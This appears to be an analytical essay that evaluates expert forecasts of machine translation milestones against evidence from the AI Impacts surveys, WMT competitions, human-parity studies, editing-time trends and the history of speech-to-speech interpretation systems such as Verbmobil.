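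### The dates in each survey

The 50 per cent dates for the three translation milestones are as follows. They do not all use the same measure.

| Survey | Measure | Fluent amateur | Subtitled films | Single document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Averaged curve | 2024 | 2026 | 2033 |
| 2016 | Median | 2023 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 2022 | Median | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 2023 | Averaged curve | 2028 or earlier | 2028 or earlier | 2033 or earlier |
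| 2024 | – | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The averaged-curve dates for 2016 come from Grace and colleagues, who list waits of 8, 10 and 16.6 years. The medians come from the writer Scott Alexander's tables comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. His dates correspond to waits of exactly 7, 10 and 20 years in 2016 and 5, 6 and 10 years in 2022. Because these are all whole numbers, they are probably the median answers of the people who named a year directly. If so, they leave out everyone who received the fixed-years form, and each 2016 median is based on only about 20 people.

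For the single document, the averaged curve in the 2016 survey gives 2033, three years earlier than the median. The averaged curve also gave the earlier date in the example of the optimist and the sceptic, and the gap here would make sense if opinions on this task were widely spread. The median moved four years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2036 to 2032. Comparing the 2016 averaged curve with the 2022 median would make the shift look like only one year.

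The 2023 dates are upper limits, because the paper charts the dates for individual tasks without listing the numbers. An earlier version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), names the six tasks that the aggregate forecast put more than ten years away. None involves translation, so all three translation milestones fall by 2033. Two of them have a tighter limit, because a chart in the final paper lists the tasks in order of date and places both the fluent amateur and the subtitled films before fine-tuning a large language model without human help. Grace and colleagues state that fine-tuning had at least a 50 per cent chance of being feasible by 2028, so the two translation tasks did as well. The single document comes later in the list, so its limit remains 2033.

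The 2016 respondents did not regard translation as especially hard. They expected machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur at about the same time as they could transcribe accented speech in a noisy place (7.8 years) and handle telephone banking calls (8.2 years). They expected learning to translate from a single document to take about as long as beating the best Go players after no more practice games than a human plays (17.6 years). Both of these later tasks require learning from very little material, which neural networks of the time were known to do poorly.

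If researchers had kept to the dates given in 2016, every wait would have been six years shorter in 2022. On Alexander's medians, the wait for the single document fell by ten years, from 20 to 10, but the wait for the subtitled films fell by only four years and the wait for the fluent amateur by two. Respondents in 2022 therefore expected the last two milestones later than respondents in 2016 had, even though neural machine translation had spread around the world in the meantime. The same thing happened with other tasks. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across the surveys, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

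Chance may be part of the explanation, since few people answered each question in 2016. Another part may be the way people answer when a task seems close but not quite done. The fluent-amateur question covers most types of text and most popular languages, so a respondent who had seen good translations of French news might still doubt that machines could manage Arabic poetry, and "five years" is a natural answer for someone with that doubt. The researchers also kept every task in the later surveys, whether or not they thought a machine had already achieved it. This kept the surveys comparable and let the researchers avoid ruling on disputed cases, but a respondent may take the question itself as a sign that the task is still undone.

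Between 2022 and 2023 the forecasts moved the other way. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 50 per cent date came forward by one year on average across the 32 tasks common to both surveys. The order of the tasks in the paper's chart of changes implies that all three translation dates came forward, and that the date for the single-document task did so by more than almost any other near-term task's. The paper describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so the wording is unlikely to be the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably accounts for much of the change.

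The evidence for each translation task is weaker. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who received the fixed-probabilities form, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The drop was 2.5 years for the single document and 2.7 for both the subtitled films and the fluent amateur. Only the drop for subtitled films is clearly different from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 4.6 years. For the fluent amateur, the interval runs from a fall of 7.6 years to a rise of 2.3. These appear to be changes in the number of years people expected to wait. If so, more than a year of each drop is the time that passed between the surveys.

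Inviting a larger pool of authors does not seem to have caused the shift. In 2023, forecasts from people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from those of the newly added authors by less than half a year on each translation task.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking for the probability within a fixed number of years produced later dates than asking for the number of years until a fixed probability is reached. The two forms should give the same result, because someone who thinks a task has an even chance of becoming feasible within 10 years should answer "50 per cent" to the first and "10 years" to the second.

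The clearest figures are for high-level machine intelligence, which the researchers define as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, people who received the fixed-probabilities form gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who received the fixed-years form gave it the same chance within 34 years. The two forecasts differed by a factor of two even though people were assigned to the forms at random, and the combined forecast of 24 years is a compromise between them.

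The gap was smaller in 2016, when the fixed-probabilities form shortened the expected wait by about 29 per cent. Grace and colleagues did not publish separate figures for translation, but they saw an effect in all their prediction questions. If the effect was equally large for the fluent-amateur milestone, the 2024 forecast would combine a date of about 2023 from respondents given the fixed-probabilities form with a date of about 2026 from the others. An error of a year or two in that forecast would therefore be weak evidence of how well the respondents understood translation.

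Nobody has established why the forms differ. A person who reads "10, 20 and 50 years" in the question may assume that the researchers expect the event to be decades away. The fixed-years form also has a weakness for tasks that seem close. A respondent who gives the fluent amateur a 60 per cent chance within 10 years is not asked about 3 or 5 years, so that person's 50 per cent date depends entirely on the shape of the gamma curve before the 10-year mark.

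The researchers gave both forms equal weight because, in 2016, they found that the forecasting literature reported the same difference but offered no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. Equal weighting is reasonable given that uncertainty, but it gives the right date only if the truth lies between the two results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, also lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

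An even larger gap appeared between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates should be close, since an occupation consists largely of tasks.

| Survey | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations |
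|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why. People who received the occupations question had first forecast the automation of four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and thinking about concrete cases may have made them more cautious. Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions into one estimate, which at least stops readers from choosing the date they prefer.

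All three translation milestones are tasks, and translator was not one of the four jobs in the survey. Judging by the gap in the table, researchers would probably have given a later date for machines replacing translators than for machines translating like a fluent amateur. Some of that difference would be justified, because professionals work to a higher standard and do more than convert sentences.

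## Translating text as well as a fluent amateur

Machines probably reached this milestone between late 2023 and 2025. The evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly compared machines with professional translators, while the milestone only requires matching a bilingual person with no training. A machine that matches professionals has clearly passed, but one that falls short of them may have passed too, so the question is still undecided for some languages and kinds of text.

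### What the question requires

Grace and colleagues print the full question in an appendix. The machine has to translate about as well as a person who speaks both languages fluently but has no skill as a translator. It has to do so for "most types of text" and "most popular languages", and difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic count too.

Fluent amateurs vary a great deal. Someone who grew up speaking Polish at home and English at school may translate a family letter well but an editorial about interest rates badly, because they never needed the Polish financial terms. A bilingual accountant might have the opposite problem. The survey gave respondents no sample of an amateur's work, so each had to imagine one. The short label in the paper's charts, "nearly as well", also sets a slightly lower standard.

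"Most popular languages" can mean more than half of the popular languages, or the languages that are most popular. This ambiguity matters less than the number of translation directions. Translating Czech into Arabic is a different task from translating Arabic into Czech, so twenty languages make 20 × 19 = 380 directions. The largest annual competition used human judges for 16 directions in 2025, so any verdict has to generalise from a small sample.

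A similar problem is how to weight different types of text. Counting every genre equally gives poetry and contracts as much weight as chat messages and web pages, whereas everyday text dominates if genres are weighted by demand for translation. The question also sets no limit on rare but serious mistakes. Amateurs make those too, so the natural reading is that the machine's translations should be about as good as theirs overall.

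### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested the system on news sentences from the 2017 WMT competition. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the Chinese original, one sentence at a time, and scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the human translators' scores.

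Under this definition, noisier measurement makes parity easier to claim. If individual sentence scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each translator is scored on 100 sentences, their averages must differ by about 7 points to be significantly different. With 2,000 sentences each, 1.5 points is enough. Microsoft's sample was fairly large, so its size was not the main problem. But a larger sample does not help if the judges cannot see the differences between translations.

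Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested this in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They took articles from the same test set that journalists had originally written in Chinese, and asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translation and a human one. Some translators saw isolated sentences and others saw whole articles. They compared the English with the Chinese to judge accuracy, but saw only the English when judging fluency.

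| What the translators judged | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference if they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human translation if they saw the whole article. Some mistakes only show up across sentences. For example, a system can confuse readers by translating a company's name in three different ways, each of them acceptable on its own. Chinese also often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he", "she" or "they". But the translators preferred the human's English even in single sentences, so context does not explain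 everything.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues also objected, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler and to follow the structure of its original language, which makes it easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation was better than the machine's. Professional translators acting as judges also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and separated human from machine translations more clearly.

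Later evidence supported the critics. Professionals re-scored entries from the 2020 competition, and Freitag and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Toral and colleagues. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reprints the full MQM scores. For English to German, two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 penalty points, compared with 2.02 for the best machine. For Chinese to English, the gap was proportionally smaller, but both human translations still scored better than every machine.

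Microsoft's claim was therefore wrong, or at least unsupported, as a claim about professional translators. But the crowd workers who could not tell the two translations apart were bilingual and mostly not translators, which makes them fairly close to the person in the survey question. This suggests that for Chinese news in 2018 the machine was already close to the amateur standard, though still clearly behind the professional one. It is only a hint, because recognising a good translation and writing one are different skills.

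### GPT-4 against junior and senior translators

Yan and colleagues came closer to the right comparison in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024). They hired translators whom a translation company had graded as junior, medium or senior by education, experience and practical proficiency. The revised paper, *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), describes a typical junior as a graduate student of the language with a year or two in the industry. The translators worked between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. In most directions the researchers collected three translations from each grade, but they found no juniors for Chinese and Hindi.

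The machine was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The researchers asked it to translate as an ordinary user would, without tuning the prompt. They had to forbid the human translators from using GPT or machine translation, because translators now rely heavily on both. Without such a rule, a "human" translation may be partly a machine's work, which is a concern for every recent comparison.

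Annotators found that GPT-4 made about as many errors in total as junior translators, and more than senior ones. It tended to translate too literally, while the human translators sometimes read too much into the background of a text.

The comparison of GPT-4 with junior translators is the best single piece of evidence for the milestone. A junior translator has studied the language at university and been paid to translate, so a fluent amateur would probably do worse on average. If GPT-4 matched the juniors with a plain prompt, it very likely matched amateurs on the same texts. But the study covered only a few translation directions and subjects, and it does not show how the model would have done in Arabic or Czech.

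### The 2025 competition

By 2025 the WMT competition had adopted most of what the critics of 2018 had asked for. Kocmi and colleagues used only texts written in the source language, gave the systems whole documents, and showed the annotators each passage in context. They also made the test harder by keeping only the news, social media and speech texts that a program predicted would be hardest to translate. Annotators marked the errors in each passage before they scored it. For two translation directions they used MQM instead.

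Professional agencies produced the human translations. For each language direction that had both a human translation and scores out of 100, the next table compares the human translation with the best machine.

| Direction | Human | Best machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human by 9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human by 4.3 |
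| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human by 3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | Human by 1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 3.0 |
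| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | Machine by 6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine by 12.9 |

In the two MQM directions, the human translation averaged fewer penalty points. From Japanese to Chinese, it averaged 3.5, compared with 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. From English to Korean, it averaged 1.9, compared with 2.5 for Shy-hunyuan-MT, a difference the organisers treat as a statistical tie. They had no human translation for English to Italian.

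Algharb, the system that won English to Chinese, is a 14-billion-parameter model adapted from the open model Qwen 3. Ten machine entries scored above the human translation in that direction. If one small adapted model can do the task this well, it is certainly feasible for a leading laboratory.

Human translations did better in the directions judged by professional translators or experienced linguists. These judges assessed English to Chinese, Japanese, Estonian, Icelandic and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese, and the human translation came first or tied for first in five of the six. In the other nine directions, the judges were either high-performing bilingual workers on Toloka or a mix of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague, and the human translation came first only in Egyptian Arabic.

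Toral and colleagues would have predicted this, since they found that professionals see differences that other judges miss. It is a reason to doubt that machines beat good professionals by as much as the table suggests, but it is not proof. Machines have less text to learn from in Icelandic and Estonian, so they would probably have trailed there under any judges, and different agencies produced the human translations.

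One check on the Serbian results partly answers that doubt. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator re-marked 40 documents in nine versions, noting both errors and especially natural, idiomatic passages. The human version had more idiomatic passages than Gemini's (4.2 per cent of words against about 3.5), but Gemini's had fewer errors and a clearly higher score. The researcher thought the official judges might have underrated the human version, but placed it level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, not above Gemini. This is only one expert's opinion on one language, but it broadly agrees with the crowd's.

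The human translations were also not the best that people can do. Kocmi and colleagues note that agencies edit them less carefully than sworn translations or published novels. That weakens any claim that machines have beaten the best translators, but it hardly affects whether they meet the amateur standard.

The human translation into Maasai scored only 9.6, so the machines' low scores cannot show how far they lag behind people. Either the human version was also poor or the annotators, who seldom agreed with one another, marked almost everything as wrong. Even so, Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili, a different language that many Maasai people also speak.

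### Kinds of text in the competition

In most directions, the best entry scored highest on fiction and lowest on speech. The best English-to-Chinese entry scored 98.3 on fiction, 92.4 on social media, 87.7 on news and 83.7 on speech. The speech texts were automatic transcripts of short YouTube clips, and recognition errors in them accounted for part of the difficulty.

The scores for fiction are less impressive than they look. The English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which the organisers did not select for difficulty. Annotators who look for errors may also give a high score to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. That loss would matter to a novelist choosing a translator, but it matters less in a comparison with an amateur, because an untrained bilingual would often lose the voice too.

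The organisers chose texts that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, so the main test is weak evidence of how well systems translate medical, legal or engineering texts. Other research groups, using separate test sets, found that leading systems still had trouble with specialised terms, unusual or badly formed input, complicated sentences, and grammatical gender in some languages. Some models also had trouble with long documents. GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the material as whole documents with the paragraph breaks intact, but Claude 4 did so for only 68 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 for 57 per cent. The organisers had to give those models the rest one paragraph at a time, which removes the context that Läubli and colleagues had shown to matter.

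The 2026 competition is less useful for this milestone. WMT (2026) planned to cover 23 directions, including new ones such as English to Thai, Indonesian and Kazakh, and to have people judge every entry that was not obviously broken. But it also encouraged translators to start from machine output, and planned no human translation for many directions. According to the instructions for a related task (WMT, 2026), the reference translations that do exist are machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed, so a system that ties with one has only matched edited machine output.

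### Forecasting from editing time

The Italian translation company Translated tried to forecast human-level translation without surveying anyone. Its professional translators correct machine suggestions, and its software records how long they take. The company's measure, Time to Edit, is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in the source. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses records of over 2 billion suggestions edited by tens of thousands of translators, in texts ranging from technical manuals to literature and speech transcripts.

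The Next Web (2023) reports that leading translators took around 3.5 seconds per word to edit machine translations in 2015 and 2 seconds by January 2023. The company Translated expected this to fall to 1 second in around five years. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* explains that even a translation that needs no editing should take about one second per word, because the translator has to read it. For a 1,000-word text, these rates amount to 58 minutes in 2015, 33 minutes in 2023 and 17 minutes at the forecast level.

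If the first figure is an average for 2015, and so belongs to the middle of that year, the fall was 1.5 seconds in 7.5 years, or 0.2 seconds a year. The line is

T = 3.5 − 0.2 × (t − 2015.5)

where T is the editing time in seconds per word and t is the date. T reaches 1 at the start of 2028.

That date depends heavily on rounding. The line reaches one second in late 2029 if the true figure for January 2023 was 2.2 seconds, and in mid-2026 if it was 1.8 seconds. The company's own statements were less precise. In a press release, Translated (2022) said "within the next several years", and MultiLingual reported "within the next decade or so".

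The choice of a straight line matters even more. A straight line that reaches one second in 2028 reaches zero in 2033, which is impossible if reading alone takes a second, so the decline has to slow down eventually. A curve in which the time above one second shrinks by the same proportion every year also passes through 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 in 2023, but it gives about 1.5 seconds at the start of 2028 and never quite reaches 1. Halfway between 2015 and 2023 the two curves differ by less than 0.2 seconds, so the company's plotted data could look "surprisingly linear", as The Next Web calls it, for years before the trend visibly bends.

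Editing time can also fall for reasons other than better translation. Translators get used to correcting machine output, the editing software improves, and customers may send easier texts or accept rougher ones. Published estimates of editing speed vary widely, which suggests that working conditions have a large effect. Averaging over billions of suggestions removes random noise, but not the effect of gradual changes in who is editing or what they edit.

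Translated benefits if customers believe the forecast. In the same announcement, Translated (2022) predicted about a tenfold rise in requests for professional translation and at least a hundredfold rise in demand for machine translation, both of which it sells. It also called the end of the trend the "singularity", when AI equals human intelligence, although its data cover only the time people spend correcting translations. This does not make the measurements false, but the company chose the measure, the translators and the straight-line trend, and outsiders cannot easily check the measurements against the raw records.

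Later coverage adds little. OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) repeated the 2015 figure, and its headline implies a date of 2030. That would be a delay of about two years, but the headline may only echo older articles, so it is weak evidence that the trend has slowed.

The target of one second is also much more demanding than the survey's milestone, because it requires a machine's work to be as quick to correct as a top professional's. An amateur's translation would take a professional longer to correct, but Translated's figures do not include any. If it took 2 seconds per word, the machines would have matched the amateur by January 2023, and if it took 1.5 seconds, the trend line would put the match in mid-2025. A company that already records editing time could measure this cheaply, and the result would be more informative about the milestone than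 extending the line.

### Whether machines have met the conditions

Machine translation very probably meets the quality condition where researchers have tested it. GPT-4 matched junior professionals in late 2023, and in 2025 the best machines outscored agency translations in most language directions. Expert judges rated machines a few points behind professionals in Japanese and Korean, but a fluent amateur would probably trail professionals by more than that. It would still be fair to leave the question undecided until untrained bilinguals have translated the same texts, though I would expect the machine to do better.

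The condition about languages looks safe too. All three difficult languages in the question were in the 2025 test. Machines scored higher than the agency in Czech and Chinese and came within 1.5 points of it in Egyptian Arabic. Egyptian is harder for them than Modern Standard Arabic, since several systems produced the standard written language when asked for Egyptian. Spanish, French and Portuguese were not in the test, but developers have more parallel text for those than for almost any other language. Hindi, Bengali, Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian had only automatic scores in 2025. I would guess the best systems pass in all five, with Bengali the least certain.

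Icelandic is the clearest case of machines translating much worse than professionals, and it has fewer than half a million speakers. Failure in Icelandic or Maasai would not count against the milestone under either reading of "popular".

The condition about types of text is the weakest. News, online posts, ordinary fiction and practical documents make up most of what people want translated, and machines seem to handle them at least as well as an amateur would. Machines may do better on technical and legal texts, because an amateur often does not know the terms. It is less certain that they match an amateur where living among speakers of a language helps more than training does, as with local slang, dialect, jokes, and messages full of misspellings and private references. A bilingual teenager may translate a cousin's text message better than any current system. If a judge counts each of these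 kinds of text separately, it becomes less clear that machines meet the condition for "most types", and no published test has tried to count them.

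## Interpreting live speech

An interpreter translates what people say while they are talking to one another. In consecutive interpretation, the speaker stops every sentence or two so that the interpreter can catch up. In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreter talks a few seconds behind the speaker. Phone apps could do rough consecutive interpretation by the end of 2009, and large companies built simultaneous interpretation into ordinary earphones in 2025. The best-known forecasters, Ray Kurzweil and Alec Ross, were therefore either right or some years early about when the product would arrive. They were much less accurate about how well it would work, and Ross promised translation with no delay, which is impossible for many ordinary sentences.

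### A chain of three programs

The older design joins three programs. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a translation program translates the text, and a synthesiser reads the result aloud. Engineers can build and improve each program separately, and the translation program can be trained on written parallel text, which is far more plentiful than recordings of interpreted speech.

This design is weak because each program treats the previous one's output as correct. "Zwei" (two) and "drei" (three) sound so alike on a bad line that Germans often say "zwo" instead of "zwei" on the telephone. If the recogniser writes "drei" for "zwei", the translator produces "We'll meet at three", and the synthesiser pronounces it clearly. The listener hears a fluent sentence and has no reason to doubt it.

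The chance that an utterance gets through the whole chain correctly is roughly

P = P(recognised) × P(translated, given a correct transcript) × P(intelligible, given a correct translation)

If the three programs have a 90, 90 and 98 per cent chance of success, P is 0.79, so the chain fails on about one utterance in five even though each program looks good on its own. A real chain can do somewhat better, because a mistake in an unimportant word may do no harm.

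One of the first projects at ATR, a Japanese research institute founded in 1986, was interpreting telephone calls. In *Spoken Language Translation Research Laboratories*, ATR's researchers later explained why speech recognition was such a problem. Explicit rules could not cover all the variation in real-world speech, so they were collecting large numbers of recordings to train statistical models. Their recognisers also checked only whether neighbouring words fitted together and almost ignored meaning, so they could produce nonsensical utterances made of plausible parts. One remedy was to estimate the reliability of each part of the transcript and translate only the reliable parts.

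Germany's research ministry spent 116 million marks on a larger project, Verbmobil, and companies added 52 million. The project ran in two phases from February 1993 to September 2000, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Project Verbmobil*. The researchers chose the narrow task of translating for business people who were arranging appointments and, later, planning trips. Wahlster's *Verbmobil Translation of Face-To-Face Dialogs* (1993) set out the goals and schedule and described the long-term vision as a portable translation device. CST's *Speech-to-speech machine translation* describes the device as something a person could carry to a meeting with speakers of other languages.

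Verbmobil's designers reduced the damage from recognition errors in two ways. Nubel (1997) describes how the recogniser passed on a word lattice, a network of possible words, instead of the single transcript used in a simple chain. A later program could then choose between "zwei" and "drei", for example by rejecting "drei" because the speaker had just said that he was busy at three. The final system also ran five translation programs side by side, so if one failed, another might still produce a translation. One program identified the purpose of an utterance, such as proposing a date, and another analysed its meaning in detail.

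Bub, Wahlster and Waibel reported that the system translated 74.2 per cent of spontaneous German speech at the end of the first phase. They attributed much of the progress to the recogniser, which got 45 per cent of words right in 1993 and 87 per cent in 1996. If its errors were independent, the 1996 recogniser would get every word of a ten-word utterance right only about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The system must therefore often have produced a usable translation from a flawed transcript.

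The project's closing book, *Verbmobil*, reports that more than 80 per cent of translations were approximately correct and 90 per cent of dialogue tasks succeeded. These are the developers' own figures, and "approximately correct" is a generous standard. But the speech was spontaneous, so the results are much better evidence than the prepared sentences of the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration. By 2000 the researchers had shown that a machine could help two people arrange a meeting. The forecast set no date for the portable device, so nobody can say whether that part was right.

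### Delay against accuracy

A simultaneous interpreter, human or machine, also has to decide when to start speaking. German makes this difficult because it often puts the main verb at the end:

"Der Ausschuss hat den Vorschlag der Kommission gestern nach langer Debatte abgelehnt."

Word for word, this is "The committee has the proposal of the Commission yesterday after long debate rejected". In English, "rejected" belongs near the beginning, but in German it is the twelfth and last word. If the last word were "angenommen" ("accepted"), the first eleven would be the same. At 150 words a minute, the last word comes 3.6 seconds after "hat". An interpreter has three options.

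| Strategy | What the listener hears | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | "The committee", a long pause, then "rejected the Commission's proposal yesterday after a long debate" | The interpreter falls behind as the speaker goes on |
| Guess | "The committee accepted the Commission's proposal" | The guess is wrong, and the interpreter must correct it aloud |
| Rephrase | "The committee took up the Commission's proposal yesterday and, after a long debate, rejected it" | More words and less natural English |

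The simplest rule for a machine is to stay a fixed number of words, k, behind the speaker. When it chooses the t-th word of the translation, it has then heard

g(t) = min(k + t − 1, n)

words of a sentence of n words. "Rejected" is the third English word, so the machine has heard k + 2 German words when it needs the verb. It has to hear all twelve, which requires k = 10, or a delay of about four seconds. With k = 3 it has heard only "Der Ausschuss hat den Vorschlag" and must guess. But a delay of ten words is wasteful in sentences where the verb comes early, so better systems decide from moment to moment whether they have heard enough to continue.

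Professional interpreters usually stay two to four seconds behind the speaker and use all three strategies. A machine that produces subtitles has an advantage over one that produces speech, because it can correct the text on screen after the speaker says the verb.

Verbmobil's researchers recognised the problem of delay early. To keep translation close to real time, Wahlster proposed "anytime modules", programs that can stop at any time and return their best result so far. The results improve the longer the programs run.

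### Kurzweil's translating telephones

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition, forecast interpreting machines several times. The earliest forecast covered here, *Machine Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1991), is a magazine column written as if he were looking back from 2020.

| Period | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Researchers demonstrate translating telephones that are imperfect but usable | Roughly right, judging by Verbmobil |
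| 2000s | Telephone companies offer the service, and English–Japanese works best | Late: the Japanese operator NTT Docomo launched one in 2012 |
| 2020 | People use translating telephones routinely, in a limited number of languages | Mostly right for phone apps, which covered more languages than he expected |
| 2020 | Almost everyone wears glasses that can also translate speech | Wrong |

The forecast in the first row deserves some credit, since Verbmobil had not yet started in 1991. Kurzweil also expected quality to drop sharply outside English, Japanese and a few European languages. Text translation today has the same gap between well-documented and low-resource languages.

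Kurzweil's more famous forecast appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book from the late 1990s with predictions for 2009. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), his review of his own record, quotes the forecast that translating telephone technology "is commonly used for many language pairs" and is "a routine capability of an individual's personal computer". His example was an English speaker and a Japanese friend who each hear the other in their own language. He graded the prediction "essentially correct", a label he gave to 12 of his 147 predictions for 2009.

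Kurzweil's evidence was mostly that such products existed. IBM had delivered English–Arabic software for laptops to the US military in 2006. Jibbigo, a Spanish–English app for the iPhone, came out in October 2009. Kurzweil wrote that no translating telephone was commercially available as of June 2009, although he also dated the launch of an Arabic app to that month. The Japanese–English version of Jibbigo, which matched his example, did not come out until 2010. It became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days, but that measures downloads, and people download many apps that they hardly use.

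The prediction was wrong as worded. In December 2009 the technology was not in common use, did not cover many language pairs, and was not a routine feature of personal computers. Microsoft began a trial of translated Skype calls, probably the closest match to what he described, at the end of 2014, at first only between English and Spanish.

Kurzweil replied that he had made his predictions by decade, so one that came true a year or two late should count. This is the weaker of his two replies, because the book gave 2009 as the year and a reader could reasonably take it literally. He also pointed out that his critics had expected such things to take many decades or never happen, so being a few years out still supported his view over theirs. This is fair, since his error was small compared with that of anyone who thought the task impossible. It is a reason to record the size of the error alongside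 the grade, but it does not make a missed date correct.

### Transcribing accented speech in noise

The AI Impacts surveys have no milestone for interpreting conversation, but they do have one for transcription, the first step in a chain of programs that interprets speech. Grace and colleagues asked when a machine could transcribe speech with "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person. In 2016, respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening within 7.8 years, by early 2024.

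Respondents were more optimistic in 2023. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait was 2.7 years shorter than in 2022 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4 years). Only seven of the 32 tasks common to both surveys showed a change clearly different from zero on this test. The change may be partly due to Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings, which OpenAI released in September 2022, just after the earlier survey closed.

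Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In October 2016, a few months after the first survey, Microsoft reported a rate of about 5.9 per cent on recorded telephone conversations, matching professional transcribers. This did not meet the milestone, because the recordings had little of the noise and few of the accents required.

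In 2024 the phoneticians Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff ran a closer test, comparing recognisers with native listeners of British English on speech in artificial noise, in pub noise and through face masks. The listeners beat every system except the largest version of Whisper, which outperformed them in every condition but pub noise. The study covered one language and one group of listeners, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar accents. Whisper may have an advantage there, since it was trained on far more accents than a typical person has heard.

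The forecast of 2024 was therefore about right for English, and probably for other widely spoken languages. It would be harder to defend for rooms where several people talk at once, but that condition is not part of the question.

Recognition errors can still matter for translation after a system reaches the milestone. Word error rate (WER) gives the same weight to writing "three" for "two" as to dropping an "um", but only the first could give someone the wrong time for a meeting.

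### One model from speech to speech

The newer design trains a single network on the whole task. The network works like a neural text translator, but it takes in sound and predicts units that each represent a short stretch of speech, often after first predicting the translation as text. A final component turns these units into audio.

Such a network can use the meaning of the whole sentence to decide between "zwei" and "drei", because it does not have to choose before it starts translating. It can also use the speaker's tone. "You're coming tomorrow" is a statement or a question depending on how the speaker says it, and a transcript without punctuation doesn't show the difference. Engineers can add a separate program for analysing intonation to a chain, as Verbmobil's did, but a single model can learn to use tone from examples. The main drawback is that recordings paired with spoken translations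 are scarce, so developers have to find matching passages automatically or generate artificial ones.

Meta's SeamlessM4T, first released in 2023, is the best-documented example of a single model that translates speech. It accepts speech in 101 languages and can produce it in 36. Meta reported BLEU scores up to 8 per cent higher than those of the best chains of separate models when the output was text, and up to 23 per cent higher when it was speech. The larger gain for speech would be expected if errors accumulate, because a chain needs an extra step to produce speech. But both figures are best cases reported by the developer, and BLEU only works on text, so scoring spoken output requires a speech recogniser, which makes its own mistakes. Meta also built a streaming version that runs about two seconds behind the speaker.

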